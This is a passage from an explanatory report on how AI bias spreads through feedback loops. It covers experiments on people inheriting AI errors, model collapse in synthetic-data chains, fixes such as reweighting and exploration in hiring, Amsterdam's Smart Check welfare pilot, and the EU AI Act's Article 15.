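In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one made random errors of the same average size. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

After 30 rounds with the biased program, people's estimates were about two points higher than when they had worked alone. In a follow-up with five times as many rounds, the shift was about five points and grew over time. People also learned from the accurate program, which reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The random errors made no significant difference.

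Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them much more than the biased one, although both had changed their estimates to the same degree. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether a tool has affected them.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the program's pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

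Of the three experiments, this one is closest to ordinary life, since people often glance at such pictures online. But participants made their second set of choices right after seeing a long series of pictures of financial managers, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

### Errors that continue without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens when the AI is taken away. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The more numerous colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 pictures. It was wrong on all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

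The task was easy enough that people working alone misdiagnosed only 6% of those ten pictures, but people who saw the AI's advice misdiagnosed 35%. After the researchers switched the AI off, this second group still made the error on 18% of similar pictures, compared with 5% in the group that had never had advice. People who had seen the advice also tended to apply the AI's mistake to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the instructions gave no answer.

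Another experiment reversed the order for half of the participants. Those who began without the AI misdiagnosed 7% of the misleading pictures, then 37% once they saw the AI's advice, so having first done the task correctly did not protect them. Those who began with the AI misdiagnosed 37%, then 33% after it was switched off, which was not a significant fall. Of all the participants in this experiment, 81% said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

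These participants were students and online volunteers, not doctors, and the test without AI came later in the same session. There is some evidence from practising clinicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

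### Human review as a safeguard

Companies and regulators often rely on a person to check a model's recommendations. The tissue experiments allow a rough test of this safeguard. Over 60 pictures, the AI alone made ten errors, people who saw its advice made three or four, and people working alone made about one. Review removed around two-thirds of the AI's errors, but the reviewers would have done better without the AI. The AI would compare better on a task that people find hard. Whether the task is easy or hard, the errors that reviewers miss are likely to be the model's systematic ones.

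A similar effect appears in recruitment. *BiasLab* (2026) reports on an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues gave people who were screening CVs recommendations from a racially biased AI. Participants chose the AI's preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, but without an AI they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. A fair-minded reviewer can therefore end up approving a biased shortlist. It is less clear how often real tools have such a bias. In an earlier test by Wilson and Caliskan, language models favoured white-sounding names in 85% of cases, whereas most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black candidates.

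A warning helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute repeated the tissue task with 175 students and told them different things about the AI beforehand.

| What participants were told | Errors on the misleading pictures, with the AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |

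The last two messages contain the same information, but only the one about errors had a statistically significant effect, and only in the later part of the phase with the AI. The differences after the AI was switched off could be due to chance. In later experiments, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the errors people adopted from the AI, but people who saw the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

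Participants who were told nothing gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI had been wrong (22%, when the true figure was 17%), but they also followed its bad advice most often. A reviewer can know a tool's overall error rate without knowing which recommendations to reject.

Reviewers also see only part of what a model does. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that staffing agencies and job boards routinely use language models to match people to vacancies before any human contact. A recruiter who checks the model's list can remove a bad match but cannot restore a good candidate the model left out.

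A reviewer who sees every candidate may still be checking the wrong output. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the same CVs with different names or pronouns. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to be hired. Most of the models still suggested lower pay for women, though the gap was under three cents in the dollar with all industries combined. Someone who checked only the hiring recommendations would conclude that the models favoured women. Telling a model to be fair, or to explain its reasoning, did not reliably reduce either difference.

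Review can also put the model's bias into the next training data. If managers approve most of a biased shortlist, the database records their approvals as human decisions, and a developer may mistake them for independent evidence that the model was right. Having managers grade each CV before they see the model's score only partly solves this problem. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's first answers also drifted toward the AI's bias, so managers who have already used the model may still grade with its bias. Grades from people who have never used the model would be a safer check.

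### How rare patterns disappear from synthetic data

A group can disappear from a new model's training data even if the previous model had no preference against that group. Suppose 1 in 1,000 biographies on a website describes a male midwife. A developer trains a model on the site, and the model writes 1,000 new biographies, which become the only training data for the next model. The process repeats for several generations.

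Suppose also that every model reproduces the frequencies in its data perfectly. There is still a 37% chance that the first new batch contains no male midwives (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). The batch might instead contain two or three, so their expected share stays the same. But once a batch contains none, later models have no examples to learn from, so male midwives cannot return. The chance that they have disappeared reaches about 84% by the tenth batch. A pattern that begins in 100 of the 1,000 biographies has almost no chance of disappearing in that time.

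Real models often speed up this loss by favouring their more likely outputs. Developers control this through a setting called temperature. For a choice between two options, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. A group with a 20% share has odds of 1 to 4, so the first model produces it with odds of 1 to 16, or about 6% of the time. If the next model learns from that output and uses the same setting, the odds become 1 to 256, or 0.4%. The minority's share falls with each new model, not just when random sampling happens to under-represent it.

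Researchers call this gradual loss of rare patterns "model collapse." It eventually makes the output less useful for everyone, but small groups tend to suffer first because they supply the fewest examples.

### Chains of image models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built chains of models to measure the effect on different groups. Two of their image sets contained digits, which they coloured to create two artificial groups, and the other two contained photographs of faces.

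In the first type of chain, each classifier learned from labels the previous classifier had given to synthetic images. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15%. The difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions also grew, by about 20 percentage points in one set of digits.

In the second type, each generation also had a new image generator, trained on the previous generator's pictures. In a set of celebrity photographs, the group the researchers treated as the minority eventually disappeared from the generated images. This result is somewhat confounded, because the first generator already reproduced the photographs poorly. The damage was also hard to predict, since in the other set of faces the images deteriorated badly but the balance between groups remained.

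A developer inside such a chain could easily miss the problem. Each classifier appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when Wyllie and colleagues compared it with the labels it had learned from. The decline showed up only when they tested the classifiers on the original data. A company that has not kept its original data cannot run this test.

### Using the loop for redress

Wyllie and colleagues also argue that developers could use a model's influence on later data to undo earlier discrimination. They draw on algorithmic reparation, a proposal by Davis and colleagues (2021) that allows an unequal distribution benefiting people harmed by past discrimination, instead of equalising accuracy or selection rates between groups. The proposal also includes the option of not using a model at all.

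The researchers simulated one version of this by changing how each model selected its training examples. Their method, STAR, draws more examples than it needs, fills an equal quota for every combination of group and label as far as possible, then fills any remaining places at random.

Suppose a model needs 100 examples and STAR draws 125, in four categories of 60, 40, 15 and 10. Each category has a quota of 25. STAR takes 25 from each of the two large categories and everything from the two small ones, for a total of 75. It then fills the remaining 25 places with more examples from the large categories. The small categories get 15 and 10 places, compared with about 12 and 8 in a random selection. The change in one batch is modest, but it can build up because the next model learns from a slightly more balanced set.

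STAR significantly reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets when Wyllie and colleagues applied it to the chains of classifiers. It failed on the fourth, a set of faces from seven racial groups, because the original generator rarely produced adequate images of people who weren't white. Selecting more examples of a group works only if the generator can make good ones. The method can also backfire because it reuses the few examples from a small group more often, which exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling and deterioration.

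The argument for redress is strongest where the original labels are the product of discrimination, because preserving them extends an old injustice. But somebody then has to decide what the data should look like instead. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas for convenience and say that no distribution can be neutrally or objectively best. In one of their experiments, the gap in favourable predictions between the groups narrowed, but the gap in error rates widened. The error gap widened partly because they counted errors against the original labels, so a model that departs from biased labels on purpose will score worse. The experiments show that deliberate selection can steer a chain of models, but they do not test whether it would help people who have suffered discrimination.

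### When the loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when people keep adding their own data. In their example, two-thirds of the female health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate model labels every new picture "nurse". If the number of pictures doubles and the model labels all the new ones, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that randomly labeled two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" would make more mistakes but leave the share at 67%.

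Their general result depends on how much a model exaggerates the bias in its own training data. Call this δ. In every round, people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. If *B* is the extra bias that has built up in the data, the model's own extra bias is *B* + δ. The data settle when new examples are on average as biased as the old ones:

*B* = (*B* + δ) × *k* / (*m* + *k*)

Solving this gives *B* = δ*k*/*m*, so the model's extra bias is

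*B* + δ = δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the extra bias cannot exceed this limit, provided δ does not grow as the dataset does. For example, if a model exaggerates by two points, the limit is ten points when it labels four-fifths of the new data and four points when it labels half. If people stop labelling, *m* is zero and there is no limit.

The tests used three kinds of data. On a set of images, half of which showed dogs, the model's share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points after dozens of rounds, even though the model was labelling 80% of the new images. Its accuracy improved over those rounds because it had more data.

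The second test used pictures of activities such as cooking. In the activities the researchers selected, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model answered "female" 90% of the time. Because this initial exaggeration was so large, the formula gives no useful guarantee. After 16 rounds, the model answered "female" at least 95% of the time, even when people labelled half of the new pictures. In activities where most people were men, the model increasingly answered "male".

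The third test used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. The share of toxic completions did not change when the model sampled its words at random from the more likely options, but it fell from 14.5% to 11.5% when the model searched for the most probable completion. The original data were 23% toxic, so the loop was exaggerating the model's existing tendency to produce less toxic text. The same kind of loop can therefore reduce a harmful pattern, but only if the model already tends to produce less of it.

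Stability is a limited goal, because a perfectly stable loop preserves the bias people first put into the data. The model that labels two-thirds of female health workers as nurses would keep doing so even if half of them became doctors, unless people supplied enough new labels.

### Language models that train on their own text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a language model on its own writing. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples.

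After every round, the researchers asked the model to identify real people's professions from their biographies. They measured the gap between how often it was right about men and about women in the same profession.

| Round | Continuing real openings | Writing from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic data | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
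| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

In the first version, the changes followed stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men. Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and argue that it begins before the usual signs of model collapse. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving while the gap widened.

The evidence for that claim is mixed. Perplexity was measured on the text the model was training on, which was increasingly its own output, so an improvement is weak evidence of better quality. In the first version, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%, a substantial loss when guessing would score 25%. In the second version, the gap returned almost to its starting point as the knowledge score dropped to the level of guessing.

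Another test suggests that the first exposure to synthetic text matters most. The researchers still generated new biographies each round, but restarted training from an earlier model instead of the latest one. With real openings, the gap rose to 17.5 after one round and was 17.9 after five. The model is also far smaller than leading systems, whose developers can filter synthetic text before using it. The study is good evidence that training on synthetic text can widen a gender gap, but weaker evidence that the gap keeps growing.

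Language models could create another loop if they favoured CVs written by language models. Applicants would then have a reason to use a model, and employers' records of successful CVs would fill up with its phrases. People who wrote their own CVs would be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the job. The models in *BiasLab* also uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, so an employer should not ask a language model whether to buy a language model for hiring.

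### What keeping the original data can prevent

Most of the worst results come from chains in which synthetic data replace human data. Developers can instead keep the original data and add synthetic examples to them, so that rare patterns keep some real examples. In the earlier case, the male midwife would remain in the training set however many biographies the models wrote. Proskurina and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and others showing that enough human data can prevent or limit model collapse. Wyllie and colleagues found that an even mixture of real and synthetic images greatly slowed the decline.

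This is a strong argument against predictions that bias must keep growing as synthetic text spreads. It is less reassuring about bias that was there from the beginning, since the original data contain it too. Data also go out of date, and developers who collect new data from the web need a way to tell which of it people wrote. New human data can also become less representative if the people a product serves badly stop using it.

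Taori and Hashimoto's limit also assumes that human labels stay the same however biased the model becomes, but the experiments on users suggest otherwise. In the follow-up with moving dots, people took on about five points of a 25-point bias, or one-fifth. If annotators also took on a fifth of a model's bias, the limit would be a quarter higher, so a limit of ten points would become 12.5. If they took on all of it, their labels would be no better than the model's, and there would be no limit.

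## Changing the data and the model to break the loop

Besides keeping their original data, developers can correct the labels, supply outcomes that nobody recorded, or try to anticipate how people will react to the decisions. Each remedy acts on a different part of the loop and usually leaves the others unchanged. For example, a lender with perfectly accurate labels still doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

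### Reweighting biased records

Reweighting leaves every label as it is but makes some records count for more than others when the developer fits the model. The weight for each combination of group and label is

weight = (share of records in the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both

At the imaginary company, half of the applicants were men, half of all applicants got an invitation, and 30% of applicants were invited men. An invited man and a rejected woman therefore each have a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 0.83. An invited woman and a rejected man each have a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25.

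With these weights, the 270 invited people without a career break count as 250 out of 500, and so do the 230 invited people with a career break. A career break no longer predicts an invitation, and a model trained on the weighted records gives everyone a score of 0.5. The company needs to know each applicant's sex to calculate the weights, even if the model never uses it, so it can't use this remedy if it deletes that column.

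The method assumes that without prejudice the two groups would have received invitations at the same rate. If one group was better qualified that year, the weights erase that difference too, and no one can tell from the records alone whether there was one. The weights also treat all women alike. If the managers were prejudiced only against mothers, the correction would be too small for mothers and too large for other women.

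### Why relabelling can backfire

Relabelling changes the recorded answers. The company could change 50 rejected women to "invited" and 50 invited men to "rejected", so that 250 of each sex have an invitation. It has to decide which 100 records to change. A common method is to score everyone with a first model and change the closest calls, which are the highest-scoring rejected women and the lowest-scoring invited men.

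At this company, that would make the problem worse. The first model scores people only by career break, so the 50 women chosen would all be without a break and the 50 men would all have one. The invitation rate would rise from 54% to 64% among applicants without a break and fall from 46% to 36% among the rest. Men and women would have equal rates in the records, but the proxy, career break, would predict invitations more strongly than before. Changing 50 women's and 50 men's records at random would instead bring the rates for applicants with and without a break to about 50%.

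A more expensive option is to have people who have never used the model regrade the old CVs. This can correct individual mistakes, provided the new graders don't share the old managers' prejudices.

### Predicting a measured outcome

Developers can also have a model predict something closer to what they care about instead of a past decision, as when a health care algorithm predicts illness instead of spending. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) describe two common shortcuts in hiring software. One is to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant. The other is to predict whether the company would hire the applicant, counting everyone who was never interviewed as a failure. Both treat the recruiter's decision as if it were a good one, and they cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

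Li and colleagues instead predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and trained only on people who had an interview. This label still depends on the judgement of the managers who make offers. Job performance would be a better measure, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data had a performance rating, and managers also write those ratings. Better labels often exist for far fewer people, so a developer who switches to one may have more missing outcomes.

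### Paying for the missing outcomes

An agency that inspects people, such as a welfare office, can investigate a random sample of the cases its model did not flag. The results give a fair estimate of the error rate among all unflagged cases, including kinds of case that nobody had thought suspicious. Random checks also give every type of case some chance of inspection. Corrections such as discarding over-sampled police records require this.

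The sample has to be large if errors are rare. Suppose 3% of unflagged applications from one group contain a serious error, compared with 6% from another. The agency would need to check about 750 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 1,430 of the 1,500 applicants investigated would have no serious error in their applications.

A lender can do something similar by accepting a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse. For example, the lender that believes only 70% of group B would repay, when the true figure is 85%, might get 2,000 applications from the group in a year. If it accepts a random 5%, it makes 100 loans and can count each one 20 times when it retrains its model. About 85 of the borrowers repay. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the lender can tell that the group's repayment rate is above its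 break-even point of 75%. If the true rate had been 70%, the lender would have lost about $20,000 on the 100 loans. At 85%, lending to all 2,000 applicants would earn it about $800,000 a year.

The lender could sample only applicants who just missed the threshold. It would lose less on bad loans, but it would still have no evidence about applicants who scored lower.

### Reject inference

Reject inference is cheaper because it requires no new loans. The lender estimates how rejected applicants would have performed, using the results of similar applicants it accepted. In the crudest version, the old model predicts the missing outcomes and the lender adds those predictions to the training data. This supplies no new information, so the next model learns to reproduce the old model's predictions.

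A better version gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. It works only if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would perform equally well. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. A loan officer meets them all and accepts the 40 who seem most reliable, and 90% of those 40 repay. Reject inference would estimate that 90% of the other 60 would also have repaid. If the officer is a good judge of character and the true figure is 60%, a lender that trusts the estimate will lose an average of $600 on each extra loan.

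Li and colleagues had a stronger case for this approach than most lenders would, because the recruiters at the company they studied never met the applicants and saw little information beyond what was in the data.

### An algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty

The company, a Fortune 500 firm, was hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and 90% of the interviews still didn't lead to a hire.

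The researchers trained two algorithms on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then had each algorithm choose from the 39,947 later applications, picking as many people as the recruiters had (2,275). The conventional algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploration algorithm started from the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty:

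score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B

B(*x*) = √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

*x* is the list of the applicant's features, *x̄* is the average list, and *V* measures how much variety the training data contain for each feature. The number 1.96 makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks people by how good they could plausibly be.

For a single rare feature shared by *n* past interviewees, the bonus is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*n*. A theatre degree would add about 0.39 to the score if 25 past interviewees had one, and about 0.20 if 100 did. The bonus is similar to the reward for variety that led language models to spread invented groups more evenly across jobs, but it covers every recorded feature, including education and work history. Both algorithms updated their data after every 100 applicants.

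Li and colleagues also tested a version of the exploration algorithm without data on race, ethnicity or sex, and a conventional model with a racial quota.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13% | 58% | 29% | |
| Recruiters | 9% | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4% | 56% | 40% | 32% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24% | 43% | 33% | 27% |
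| Exploration without race, ethnicity or sex | 14% | 63% | 23% | Slightly below 27% |
| Conventional algorithm with quota | 19% | 58% | 24% | About 10% |

Both main algorithms chose much stronger candidates than the recruiters did, by the company's standard. But the conventional algorithm cut the Black and Hispanic share of the candidates chosen by more than half, while the algorithm with exploration more than doubled it. Women's share rose from 34% to 41% with the conventional algorithm and to 38% with exploration.

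Removing race from the exploration algorithm mostly helped Asian applicants. They were so common in the data that their race had lowered their exploration bonus. Without that information, their less common educational and work backgrounds made them look more distinctive.

The quota's poor result is weak evidence against quotas in general. The quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic person each time, however strong or weak the batch was. A quota over a whole year would leave the model more room to choose.

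### How strong is the hiring evidence?

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting, which counts an interviewed applicant more heavily if recruiters seldom interviewed similar applicants. They also checked the result in other ways.

The first check used only people who had actually been interviewed. The researchers listed the half that the exploration algorithm ranked highest and the half that a model of the recruiters' preferences ranked highest. The company had hired 17% of the people only on the algorithm's list, compared with 6% of those only on the recruiter model's list.

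The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed another check. If recruiters could see quality that the data missed, the strictest recruiters should have picked the best people. Their choices were no better than those of lenient recruiters. The researchers also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

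Together, these checks are good evidence that the recruiters were overlooking strong candidates. There is less evidence that exploration itself helped. The two algorithms began with identical predictions, so prediction alone could explain the improvement over the recruiters. The researchers found no sign that either algorithm learned anything during the 16 months of the test, partly because the test used old records. If the exploration algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five.

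To study how the algorithms learn, Li and colleagues simulated a year in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would hire every one it interviewed. The exploration algorithm detected the change much sooner than the conventional one, which had few results to learn from because it rarely selected Black applicants. When the researchers instead simulated a decline in the quality of a minority group's applicants, the exploration algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected. Exploration therefore doesn't guarantee any group a lasting share of interviews. It also wouldn't correct prejudice among the managers who make the final decision, because the algorithm learns from their choices.

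### Who bears the cost of exploration

When the number of interviews is fixed, interviewing more unfamiliar applicants means interviewing fewer others. Asian applicants would have had about 320 fewer interviews under the exploration algorithm than the recruiters gave them. The company may also make fewer hires. In the main estimates, exploration produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional algorithm, although the researchers found no statistically significant difference when they tracked the two over time.

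The benefits go largely to later applicants and to the company's future recruiting. Some may go to rival firms, which can hire the kinds of workers who proved successful without paying for the trial. That gives each firm a reason to let others explore first. Li and colleagues also warn that the gains could shrink if every firm adopted such an algorithm, because the firms would then compete for the same overlooked people.

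People given the unusual chance can also be harmed. A candidate who fails an interview loses an afternoon, but a borrower who defaults can have a damaged credit record for years. A lender could reduce the harm by making its experimental loans small.

Exploration is much harder to justify in bail decisions. Courts learn only from the defendants they release, so exploring would mean releasing some people whom the court believes to be dangerous. Those defendants would benefit, but the risk would fall on potential victims who never agreed to the experiment. Comparing lenient and strict judges avoids adding to that risk.

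A doctor can't withhold a treatment known to work just to improve a model's data. Randomised trials are acceptable when experts are unsure which treatment is better and patients consent. A hospital can sometimes learn what it needs from an extra test instead. Scanning a random sample of consenting patients whom a model rated low-risk would reveal missed cases without denying anyone care. But even if the scan itself is harmless, it can lead to false alarms and needless treatment.

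### Testing for effects that appear later

Random samples show what would happen if a lender approved different people today, but not how a new policy would change who applies in five years. Developers use simulations to estimate that. A simulation needs a starting population, a decision rule and an assumption about how people respond. The developer runs it for many rounds under each of several rules and compares the results.

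*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) describes a mathematical test for whether a small disparity will grow. In the simplest case, the test finds the factor by which a small gap is multiplied each round. If the factor is 1.1, a one-point gap becomes about 2.6 points after ten rounds. If it is 0.9, the gap shrinks to about 0.35. When several quantities affect one another, the test uses the spectral radius, which is the long-run growth factor of the fastest-growing disturbance. The paper also warns that adjusting a decision threshold may satisfy a fairness rule at first, but feedback may then erode the improvement, which a simulation that stops after one round would miss.

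Developers can also build long-run effects into the decision rule. Fairness rules that equalise current selection rates can harm the group they are meant to help, so a bank might instead maximise profit on the condition that no group's average credit score falls. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, based on Liu and colleagues' model, this condition would let the bank lend to 79% of the group.

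But that limit assumes that a default removes 150 points from a borrower's score. If it removes 200, the bank can lend to only 64% of the group without lowering its average score. Lending to 79% would lower the average by 13 points, even though the bank's simulation predicted no harm. A cautious developer would try a range of values and choose a policy that causes no harm under any of them, which may mean refusing some people who would have benefited. Credit score changes are easy to measure afterwards, but it is much harder to guess how many people will study harder, stop applying or rewrite their CVs, and a simulation's result can depend entirely on that guess.

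People outside the company can sometimes change the data too. Baumann proposes ways for users of music streaming services to coordinate their behaviour to make recommendations fairer to emerging artists. The users don't need access to the model, but enough of them have to take part.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that few outsiders get to evaluate the AI systems that public agencies use. Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city disclosed several versions and ran tests for journalists, who published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

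The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with serious errors. An investigator can demand an applicant's bank records or visit their home, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The labels were a weak point because they came from city employees' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

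Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for this first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
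| All applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants not needing investigation whom it still flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests that the model treated Dutch applicants worse, while the other three suggest that it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the measure in the third row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that standard, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

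The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting and its side effects

The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose cases had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else. This nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

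But the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew on the measure in the table's second row. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap widened too. When groups have different true rates of error, an imperfect model generally can't meet all of these standards at once, but a more accurate model can still improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

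Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected before the pilot that treating migrants equally on average could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postal codes. Baumann's work supports the general concern, since it identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the project altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

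### What the live pilot found

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than staff did.

The pilot supported neither claim. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also changed direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

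One fairly clear reason for the excess flags is that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If those shares were exactly 50% and 7%, and the two populations were otherwise alike, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance.

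Nobody has established what caused the reversed bias, and raising the threshold would not necessarily have fixed it. The weights had balanced the errors in one set of past applications, but that did not guarantee they would do so for new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a relative difference of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Such a result from a pilot of this size would neither prove bias nor rule it out.

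The accounts also disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same cases. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation began.

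### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. He and others wanted about another 12 months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

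Smart Check is good evidence that a correction can work on past data and fail on new cases. The city stopped before retraining the model on cases the model had selected, so Smart Check provides no evidence about a feedback loop.

Ending the project also left the original problem in place. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Baumann helped build a system with a similar purpose for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses predictions to offer people rental assistance proactively. Such a system could still overlook some groups, but people it selected by mistake would get an offer of help instead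 of an investigation.

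## Law, audits and withdrawal from use

Amsterdam ended Smart Check without being forced to by a court or regulator. Since then the European Union has passed the AI Act, whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and welfare decisions. One of these duties explicitly covers feedback loops. The Act's list of high-risk policing uses is narrower and mostly covers assessments of individuals, so a tool that forecasts only places, as PredPol did, appears to fall outside it.

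### Which loops Article 15(4) covers

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets a duty on feedback loops for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into use. Developers must do all they can to stop biased outputs from "influencing input for future operations", and must mitigate any loops that remain. This wording fits some of the five loops better than others.

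| Loop | What the decision changes | Fit with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The data for the next model | Clear |
| Feature | A person's record, such as a credit score | Clear, because the record is an input |
| Sampling | Who applies or keeps using a product | Arguable, because inputs change only indirectly |
| Individual | People's skills or behaviour | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Outcome | The result the model predicted | Clear only if the result returns as data |

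The EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after release. It therefore excludes a credit model that is never updated, even if the model lowers the scores of people it refuses and then refuses them again. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) argues that such loops may still breach Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout a system's life. That would help where a loop makes a model less accurate, but not where a prediction is self-fulfilling. If a lender's high interest rate causes the defaults its model forecast, the model is accurate.

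### Whether yearly retraining counts as learning

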